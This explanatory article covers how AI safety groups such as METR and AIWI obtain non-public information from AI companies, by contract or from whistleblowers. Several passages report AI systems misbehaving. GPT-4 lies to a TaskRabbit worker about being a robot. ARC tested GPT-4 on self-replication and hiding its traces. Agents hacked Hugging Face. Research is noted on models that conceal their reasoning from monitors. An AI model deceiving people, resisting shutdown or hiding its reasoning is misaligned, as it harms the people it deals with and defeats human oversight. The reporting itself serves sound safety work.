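# Independent AI safety groups as recipients of non-public information from AI companies and their staff

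## Who knows what inside AI companies, and who outside is told

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their employees work with systems that nobody else has used, and know a good deal about them that the public does not. Some of this non-public information (facts, documents, data, or access to the models themselves) reaches non-governmental organisations, independent of the developers, that test AI systems, investigate accidents or advise worried employees. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

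Independent safety groups receive non-public information from AI companies in two ways. In authorised access, the developer shares it, usually under contract. In employee-initiated disclosure, a current or former employee shares it without the developer's permission. Both practices are recent. The list of assessments on METR's home page begins in March 2023, with GPT-4 and Claude. Employee-initiated disclosure became a public issue in June 2024, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024), more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn".

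### What insiders know

When only a company's own staff use a model, outsiders cannot observe it and may not know it exists. Anyone can probe the model once the company sells it. Apollo Research's *Our current governance efforts* lists a report and a policy memorandum on the governance, or lack of governance, of this "internal deployment".

The best guide to what AI companies know and outsiders don't is probably the information that four companies gave METR in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the group access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers. They also told METR what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI at work, and how fast progress was going. METR wanted to know whether agents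 inside a company could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, which depends on how much work staff hand to the agents and who monitors them.

Developers publish some of their safety test results and choose which ones. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with protections that its own employees think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. Only the people who saw the tests would know. The paper adds that the company's conduct might not be illegal, or at least not clearly so.

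In one incident in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but most of the information needed to explain it was in OpenAI's transcripts, which record what each agent did and often what it "thought" while doing it.

Security weaknesses belong on the list too, especially those that might let a foreign state steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. So do designs for future systems. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in the summer of 2026 some AI-company workers were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. This would be important news for outside groups, which read chains of thought to find out what agents are doing. Such work is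 also among the things companies guard most closely, because a rival could copy it.

### The two routes compared

Authorised access requires the developer's consent, which the developer can usually withdraw. In METR's 2026 exercise, any of the four companies could have dropped out silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. An employee who gives information to an outside group on their own initiative does so without the company's agreement, and the company may not find out until later, if at all.

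Authorised access tends to give outside groups more material than an employee can, but the developer chooses it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had flagged gaps. They could notice the gaps because they already had a large body of data for comparison. An employee may know exactly what the company would rather withhold, but will normally know only the part their own job touches, and the people they tell have little to check it against.

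When a company shares information with a safety group under a contract, both sides know who is involved. Employees who share information on their own can sometimes stay anonymous, and about half of those who signed the 2024 letter did.

Outside groups and employees face legal risks that differ in kind and size. An outside group that breaks its contract risks a lawsuit and the end of its access. An employee risks their job, a claim for breach of confidentiality and, in some cases, very valuable shares. Employees who go to an outside group are particularly exposed. Bullock and Arnold examined the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2025, and found that it would protect people who report dangers to government officials or inside the company, but not those who tell the media or a watchdog.

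The routes can be hard to tell apart. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of leaking to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. But OpenAI had named Korbak to the team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a policy proposal with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets before sharing it.

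OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, and that Signal was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle who is right. The case shows that staff may have permission to talk to an outside group through one channel or about one subject, while it remains disputed whether they may use other channels or discuss other subjects.

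### Who receives the information

Outside groups use what they learn in different ways. Evaluators test models and review companies' claims about them. METR does both, and many of its reviews are of risk reports, in which a developer explains how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the narrower job of reviewing what Anthropic writes about chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

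Most of this work needs the developer's cooperation. METR's home page labels each assessment as either a partnership or done without company involvement. Of the 22 assessments listed after METR added Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could assess without asking the developers because anyone can download the model weights.

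Redwood Research is mainly a research group. It is relevant here because its staff know how to read agent transcripts, and an investigation can bring them in temporarily.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises employees and tries to receive as little secret information as it can. An employee who is unsure whether something is wrong sends a question through an anonymous, encrypted tool, leaving out anything confidential. AIWI looks for independent experts on that question and passes back their answers. If the employee is still worried, AIWI helps them find advice from organisations with legal privilege, which means the law protects what a client tells them, and helps find money for the costs. AIWI says that most insiders seek support far too late, which is one reason it takes questions from people who have not decided to act.

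Watchdogs collect what they can find and publish it. For example, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, corrected readers who assumed that METR had standing access to unreleased models, and reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. That claim is now out of date, but publishing it was useful, and a group with contracts to protect might well have kept quiet.

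Journalists also publish, but they have no agreement with the developer about its secrets, and they report news rather than assess risk. They can make an issue public quickly. A Vox investigation exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute may test the same models as METR, but they answer to ministers or legislators. A disclosure to a government official can also have legal protection that a disclosure to a nonprofit lacks. METR is not entirely separate from government, since the AI Security Institute helps fund it and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance.

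### The agreements that bind people and groups

A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person or group to reveal specified information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise a company, even using publicly known facts. OpenAI used both in the exit papers that caused trouble in 2024. According to Bullock and Arnold, departing employees had to sign or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law had not changed, so any developer could propose such terms again, and that a threat of legal action can silence someone even if the company would lose in court.

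Outside groups also sign non-disclosure agreements as a condition of access. In METR's first work with GPT-4 and Claude, the agreements covered everything. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and that nobody should describe the work as an audit.

The group lacked a right to publish, meaning the contractual freedom to release findings without the developer's approval. The extent of this right varies. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. METR's agreements for the Frontier Risk Report gave the companies no power to approve the public text, but the companies did decide which of their own non-public facts could appear in it. METR sent them a draft one week ahead to give them notice. In September and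 October 2026, the right to publish was again in dispute for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems.

A developer may demand that information be redacted, or removed, from a text before publication, but the outside group may still know what was removed. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report on sabotage by AI models, it saw drafts with and without the redactions and judged them justified on balance. A group can also publish a redaction summary statement, which explains whether the removed information mattered to its conclusions. According to the statement at the start of the Frontier Risk Report, nothing the companies had removed was important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

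The usefulness of a note about redactions depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. METR says it flagged a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that this was a subjective call. Some interesting supporting detail was redacted without specific mention. Readers who trust METR learn that its conclusion holds despite the redactions, but not what the redacted evidence was.

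### What "independent" can mean

People who call a group independent may have any of four things in mind, and a group can have one without the others.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use from these companies, which has value even though it isn't money.

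Personal independence depends on where people used to work, whom they write papers with, and where they hope to work next. It is hard to achieve in a field this small. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought whose co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Greenblatt publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, then worked on it under contract to METR, and METR later hired him. None of this proves bias, and the same closeness makes these people competent to do the work. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says that it discloses in its assessments the conflicts it cannot remove.

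Editorial independence means control over methods, conclusions and wording. In a contract, it takes the form of a right to publish, but a group with that right can still soften its wording.

Independence of access is the scarcest kind of independence. A group has it if it can keep examining a developer even if the developer dislikes the results. No outside group that relies on a company's voluntary cooperation has it, and the companies also choose which groups to let in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

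### The price of a promise

Chowdhury's remark touches on the central difficulty, which is that an outside group learns more if it promises secrecy, but the promise limits what it can tell the public.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how confidentiality affects the group's everyday work. The group sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New staff go through a mock interrogation to practise not answering.

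Some of the rules affect what METR staff can say in public debate. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain capability. They should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because that gives away information by elimination. The policy also warns against betting on such matters in public prediction markets. These rules are sensible if the aim is to prevent leaks, but they also mean that some of the best-informed people outside the companies cannot casually correct a newspaper or politician who is wrong about the state of the technology.

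Working relationships with AI companies, as well as contracts, can limit what an outside group publishes. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR says that the need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author might cut such claims, but readers cannot tell how many were cut or what they had in common, so they have to take METR's word that the omissions don't change its conclusions.

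The case for accepting these terms is that outside groups may otherwise learn much less. A group that has promised nothing can publish whatever it finds, but it will usually find only what a company has published or someone has leaked. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI had eventually provided. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, editing and redacting, they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident.

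## 2022 to 2024: informal access and the employees' request for an outside recipient

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it had more than 50 outside experts, including ARC Evals, look for dangers in the model. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, also tested Anthropic's Claude. The team later became METR, whose access to AI companies grew out of these early tests.

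### What ARC Evals could and could not test

The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help, by copying itself to other computers, getting money and avoiding shutdown. A language model only produces text, so the team connected GPT-4 to a short program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up more copies and make itself more robust.

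OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the tests. GPT-4's tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its own traces on the server it was using. In one example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

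Even so, ARC Evals found the versions it tested ineffective at the larger task of replicating and surviving. But the team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of the tasks), and someone who could might have gotten it to do tasks it had failed. The team also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. The tests may well have understated what the released version could do.

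OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge these risks in the released version. The model was available to the public by the time OpenAI published this. The overview near the front of the same document was more reassuring. There OpenAI called the evaluation preliminary and concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own, but did not mention that ARC had not tested the final model or done its own fine-tuning.

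The team's own research paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), was more cautious. The team built four simple agents from language models and gave them 12 tasks, but the agents could complete only the easiest. The researchers warned that this did not rule out far more capable agents in the near future, and they expected that fine-tuning the existing models could produce substantially better ones.

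### METR's correction

In a post introducing that research, ARC Evals said it had "public partnerships" with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their AI systems. Some people concluded that the group was an auditor, or planned to become one. The group published a correction after changing its name to METR.

METR called the tests informal pilots of what an audit might involve. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a company's decision to release a model, and METR had not had enough access for a proper evaluation. The companies had given it some non-public access and free computing credits for research, but had not formally committed to letting it test future models. METR added that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluations for others to use, and that it could succeed at this without being an auditor.

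METR's staff explained in an online discussion that the correction was made because they were worried about "safety-washing", which here means giving a company a reputation for caution that it has not earned. People seemed to believe that METR officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if anything really concerning was happening. Anyone who believed this would have taken METR's silence as good news, even though METR had promised to keep its findings confidential whatever they were.

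The same discussion covered why there was so little outside evaluation. An Anthropic researcher had argued that the field urgently needed widely respected third parties. METR's staff partly agreed, saying they were short of people and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But they thought the companies' willingness to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than METR's capacity or expertise did, especially for work that takes METR little labour, such as commenting on a company's draft safety policy or placing an employee inside the company to observe. If a formal arrangement existed and METR then lacked the staff for some evaluation, they expected both sides would want to tell the public that the gap was METR's fault.

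METR had an interest in this argument because it wanted the access. The companies had some good reasons to hold back. Each outside tester might leak an unreleased model's abilities, and each tester's account is another that an intruder could break into. OpenAI had already suffered such a theft, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Fine-tuning access also takes engineering work, possibly in the busy weeks before a launch, because the company has to let outsiders retrain a model without letting them copy its weights. OpenAI's own published safety assessment of GPT-4 also left out custom fine-tuning. And people who work closely with a new model may learn things about its design that a rival would like to know. OpenAI published GPT-4 without stating its size or training method, and cited competition as one of its reasons.

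The engineering work required is a good explanation for the lack of fine-tuning, but a poor one for not asking METR to read a draft policy. Fear of leaks and lost trade secrets can justify limits on what testers see and repeat. It less clearly justifies stopping METR from publishing a bare conclusion, such as that it had been unable to test the final version. OpenAI itself published that fact about GPT-4.

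### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI was meanwhile imposing much harsher terms on departing staff than those in the confidentiality agreements METR had chosen to sign, and the staff had a great deal to lose by refusing. A Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* describes an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. This secrecy probably helped the practice to last, since people who had signed could not warn those who left after them.

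Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign. He had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. On 11 May he confirmed his refusal in a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he said that the shares he had given up were about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put their value at $1.7 million to $2 million. Vox published its investigation on 17 May.

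Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' shares. The signature makes his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

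OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from the standard papers and to release former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Outsiders cannot easily check how far the releases went, because anyone the company missed would still have been barred from saying so. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed.

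Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June 2024 and would not enforce them in older agreements.

These changes gave former employees more freedom to express opinions, but did not let them pass non-public information to an outside group. Kokotajlo pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. A former employee could now publicly call OpenAI reckless, but could still breach their contract by showing METR the internal test result behind that opinion.

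### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, says that the company fired him after he shared a document with outsiders. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Citing a person with knowledge of the situation, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired him and one other researcher.

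Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said that the previous year he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback. By his account, the copy still linked to some internal slides, but the researchers could not open the link. He said that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI and "happened all the time".

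When Aschenbrenner pressed OpenAI on what had been confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He thought this was already public, because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan when it set up his team. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation. He had not at first remembered who had received the document, which was more than six months old by then.

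Aschenbrenner had earlier written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was badly prepared to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or key algorithms. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning. He says OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that, without this warning, it would only have warned him over the later document. He also says a lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and government, and about his team's loyalty to the company.

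OpenAI disputes this, saying in a statement carried by The Star that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". According to Futurism, it told Business Insider that it shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with how he described its work. It did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

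Aschenbrenner's account is detailed, but it gives only one side of a bitter dispute. OpenAI's denial covers the security concerns and does not settle whether the shared document contained anything secret, which outsiders cannot judge without reading it. Even by his own account, Aschenbrenner relied on what he thought was common practice among colleagues in sharing the document, and he checked it for sensitive material himself. A written rule about who could approve such exchanges would have protected him if he had followed it and given OpenAI a clearer case if he had not.

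He too refused to sign an exit agreement, although OpenAI offered him shares worth close to $1 million. He answered "Quite possibly not" when asked whether someone who had signed could have given the same interview.

### The Right to Warn letter

The employees' open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 4 June 2024, the same day as the interview. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

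The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the limits of their systems and safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They also argued that whistleblower law was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

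They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other benefits.
- The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with its board, with regulators, and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
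- The company will support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with the public or any of those recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request for an anonymous process goes well beyond an ordinary company hotline. "Verifiably" suggests that employees should be able to check for themselves that nobody can trace a report back to them. A concern is also harder to suppress if it reaches a regulator and an independent organisation as well as the board. The signatories made open criticism conditional on protecting trade secrets, but attached no such condition to the anonymous process. They may have meant employees to share confidential information through it, since the recipients would often need that information to judge whether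 a concern was sound.

The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, the signatories argued, employees should remain free to take concerns to the public. A company could therefore reduce public disclosures by building a channel that its staff trusted.

The signatories did not define when a process is adequate or when it has failed. An employee who hears nothing for a month may conclude that the board has ignored the warning, while the board may still be investigating. If the employee then goes to a newspaper, the company can say that they broke the bargain, and nobody has the job of deciding who is right.

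### Who would receive the warnings?

The signatories did not name an independent organisation or explain how to choose one. METR had the expertise, but its confidentiality agreements and its need for access would have made it an awkward choice. If an OpenAI employee had told METR that the company was misreporting its tests, METR would have had to choose between confronting OpenAI, which might have ended its access to the models, and failing the employee by doing nothing.

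Personal ties also complicate the choice. Daniel Ziegler, who organised the letter with Kokotajlo, has worked at both Redwood Research and METR. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, became executive director of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Employees might more readily trust an organisation whose staff they know, but a company could cite those ties to argue that the organisation was not independent.

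It is also unclear what the organisation could do with a warning. It might only advise the employee, or it might question the company, inspect documents, alert a regulator or publish what it had learned. It could inspect documents only with the company's consent or a legal power to demand them, and publish only with permission or a willingness to defend itself in court. Anonymity makes the work harder, because the organisation may not know whether a warning comes from a senior engineer or from someone repeating a rumour. If only four people saw a test result, asking the company about it could expose the source.

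The proposal also left open who would check the organisation. It might receive a serious warning, wrongly dismiss it, and tell no one. The employee would have used the proper process, and the company could say that an independent body had found no problem, while the public would not know that anyone had raised a concern. The signatories did not propose an appeal, a deadline for replies or a published count of warnings received. A short statement of principles could hardly settle all of this, but a company could have accepted every principle and still picked a weak recipient or one friendly to the company.

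Critics at the time complained that the employees had revealed very little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific allegation from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article that came out with the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt thin. An outside organisation with access to the test records could have checked the allegation fairly quickly, while newspaper readers could only weigh Kokotajlo's report of what colleagues believed against Microsoft's denial.

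The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn thought existing law offered more protection than the signatories assumed. In about 45 states, including California, courts or legislatures recognise "public policy" exceptions to an employer's usual freedom to dismiss people. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), Kohn said these should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody had broken a law. But he was talking about reports to the authorities, so his argument might not help an employee who went to a nonprofit instead.

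### The companies' responses and the complaint to the SEC

OpenAI said it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also told Axios that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond.

The hotline had opened in about April 2024, before the letter, and the committee was formed in late May. Both might help an employee whose manager was ignoring a problem. But both were internal, and OpenAI was replying to people who had asked for an external channel. Its reply included no independent organisation. OpenAI also published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 (AIWI gives both April and October as the date). The policy prohibits retaliation and, since a revision in January 2026, states that employees may report to government agencies.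 AIWI criticises the policy because its protections may be voluntary promises with no legal force, and because it does not clearly separate the people who handle concerns from the company's lawyers and executives.

Some OpenAI whistleblowers instead filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that, in a letter of 1 July 2024 written on their behalf, "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers urged the agency to act swiftly and aggressively.

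The complaint was based on an SEC rule that bars companies from impeding people's communication with the agency about possible violations of securities law. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer said that OpenAI's agreements prohibited such communication and made employees give up any right to whistleblower awards.

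In July, five US senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) also wrote to him, citing a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of a later model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date. Grassley asked for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

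The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, according to AIWI. The rule the whistleblowers relied on covers reports to the SEC about securities law, so even a complete win would have done little for an engineer who was worried about a model's dangerous abilities and wanted an independent expert to look at the evidence, but had no sign that anyone had misled investors. In December 2024, a service called Third Opinion began offering AI employees anonymous expert advice without needing the companies' cooperation. State and federal lawmakers took up wider protections in 2025.

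## From December 2024: anonymous expert advice and support for whistleblowers

An employee who sees something worrying at an AI company may not know whether it is a problem. The colleagues who could explain it may be responsible for it, and an outside expert would normally need details that the employee has promised to keep secret. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, the former tech entrepreneurs who founded AIWI, kept hearing about this difficulty from people in the industry, so they launched Third Opinion, a free service, in December 2024.

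### How Third Opinion works

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process, which has five main stages:

1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and sends it through an online form. The form works only over Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. AIWI takes no email address, so the employee has to keep logging in to look for a reply.
2. AIWI and the employee talk on an anonymous call, with the camera off and no real names. They improve the question and discuss who could answer it. The employee can suggest experts, and can refuse to send the question to anyone whose name they don't know.
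3. AIWI approaches the experts. They see the question only after agreeing not to pass on the question, the answers or the fact that it came through Third Opinion.
4. The experts answer, which can take several weeks. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions.
5. The employee decides whether to stop there or ask AIWI for an introduction to an organisation that can receive confidential information under legal privilege. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

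If the question contains no confidential information, the employee has a good argument that they have not broken a confidentiality agreement. The experts, many of whom were already studying the subject, can keep publishing on it without worrying that they have received a trade secret. AIWI also has less to reveal if a court forces it to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted.

### Where identity could leak

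AIWI learns the employee's question, the type of organisation they work for (so that it can avoid experts with ties to the employer) and what they sound like on the call. The experts see only the reworded question. By default the employee doesn't learn who the experts are, which makes it harder to judge how much to trust their answers.

The employer should learn nothing, but AIWI says it cannot guarantee this. A work computer may record the visit, so AIWI tells people to use their own device and, if possible, a public network they rarely use. It also suggests rewriting the question with a language model that runs on the employee's own machine, to remove their writing style.

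The content of the question may be harder to disguise. AIWI asks employees to consider whether a well-informed colleague who read it could tell where it came from. Companies also have new ways to search for a source. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly gave it news articles, and it looked for employees who had had access to the leaked information. A company could do the same with a carelessly worded question if it obtained one.

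Merely talking to outsiders may count against an employee. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired that autumn. Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of the firings, but employees who read his statement have a reason to hide that they talk to such organizations, as well as what they tell them.

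### An invented example

Suppose an engineer named Priya reads in her AI company's new safety report that the company tested whether its latest model could help with cyberattacks and found little to worry about. Based on logs she uses in her job, she thinks the testers used a version from three weeks before training ended and gave it one attempt at each task, neither of which the report mentions.

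Her first draft of a question is "Is it misleading that we tested an early version of our model for hacking and gave it only one try?" This would be easy to answer, but it reveals two unpublished facts, and anyone who had read that month's safety reports might guess the company. After talking to AIWI, she asks something more general:

- How much can the last weeks of training change a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities?
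- How much can the score depend on the number of attempts?
- What should a developer publish about the version it tested and the method it used, and what have leading developers published in the past?

An expert might reply that late training matters little if it only changes the model's tone, but could matter a lot if it teaches the model to use new tools. Testing a model with one attempt per task may badly understate what a patient attacker could achieve with fifty. OpenAI's outside testers also lacked the final version of GPT-4, according to the company's report on the model.

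Priya now knows she needs to find out what happened in training after the test. She can check records she already has permission to use, or ask the testing team a precise question that sounds like ordinary professional curiosity.

The expert cannot tell her whether the test happened as she thinks, because another team may have repeated it on the final model and kept the results somewhere she can't see. The expert also cannot tell her whether anyone meant to mislead the public, or whether the law would protect her if she spoke up. The answer would be poor evidence to show a journalist, because the expert never saw the logs.

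The more identifying details someone removes from a question, the more likely they are to leave out something that would have changed the expert's answer. If Priya doesn't mention that the last three weeks of training were mostly about hacking, because that would identify the company, the expert may wrongly reassure her.

### Lawyers, stored evidence and money

If Priya is still worried, she needs a lawyer. AIWI can help her find one and, where the law allows, put the lawyer in touch with the experts who answered her question. This is useful because few lawyers who understand whistleblowing also understand how to test a language model.

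AIWI recommends getting legal advice before raising a serious concern, even inside the company. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (AIWI, 2025) cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This is weaker evidence against internal reporting than it looks, because most people start internally anyway. By AIWI's own count, 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 did. The two figures cover different groups, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much riskier an internal report is. The advice is still sensible, since a lawyer can help more before an employee has signed or sent anything.

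Psst.org, a nonprofit whose founders include Scorah and the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, offers free legal advice and somewhere to store evidence. It began accepting submissions in January 2025, on the day of President Trump's inauguration, according to the journalism magazine CJR (2025). According to Psst's deposit page, people can use its online Safe to send information to its lawyers immediately, keep it encrypted until someone else deposits something similar, or store it privately with a date stamp. The date stamp makes it harder for an employer to claim that a record made before a dispute was invented afterwards.

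People who want Psst to contact them must confirm that they are seeking legal advice, since this brings the conversation under privilege. They can remain anonymous, but Psst needs some contact details, such as a new encrypted email address without their name. Psst also warns visitors to its *Safe* that their employer may already have logged the visit if they are reading the page on a work device.

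The protection has limits. TIME points out that a lawyer has access to the key that decrypts the Safe, so an opponent could sue Psst to try to get it. The Safe also runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly easier to attack than an app like Signal. Legal privilege is limited too, since it only helps against people who respect the law.

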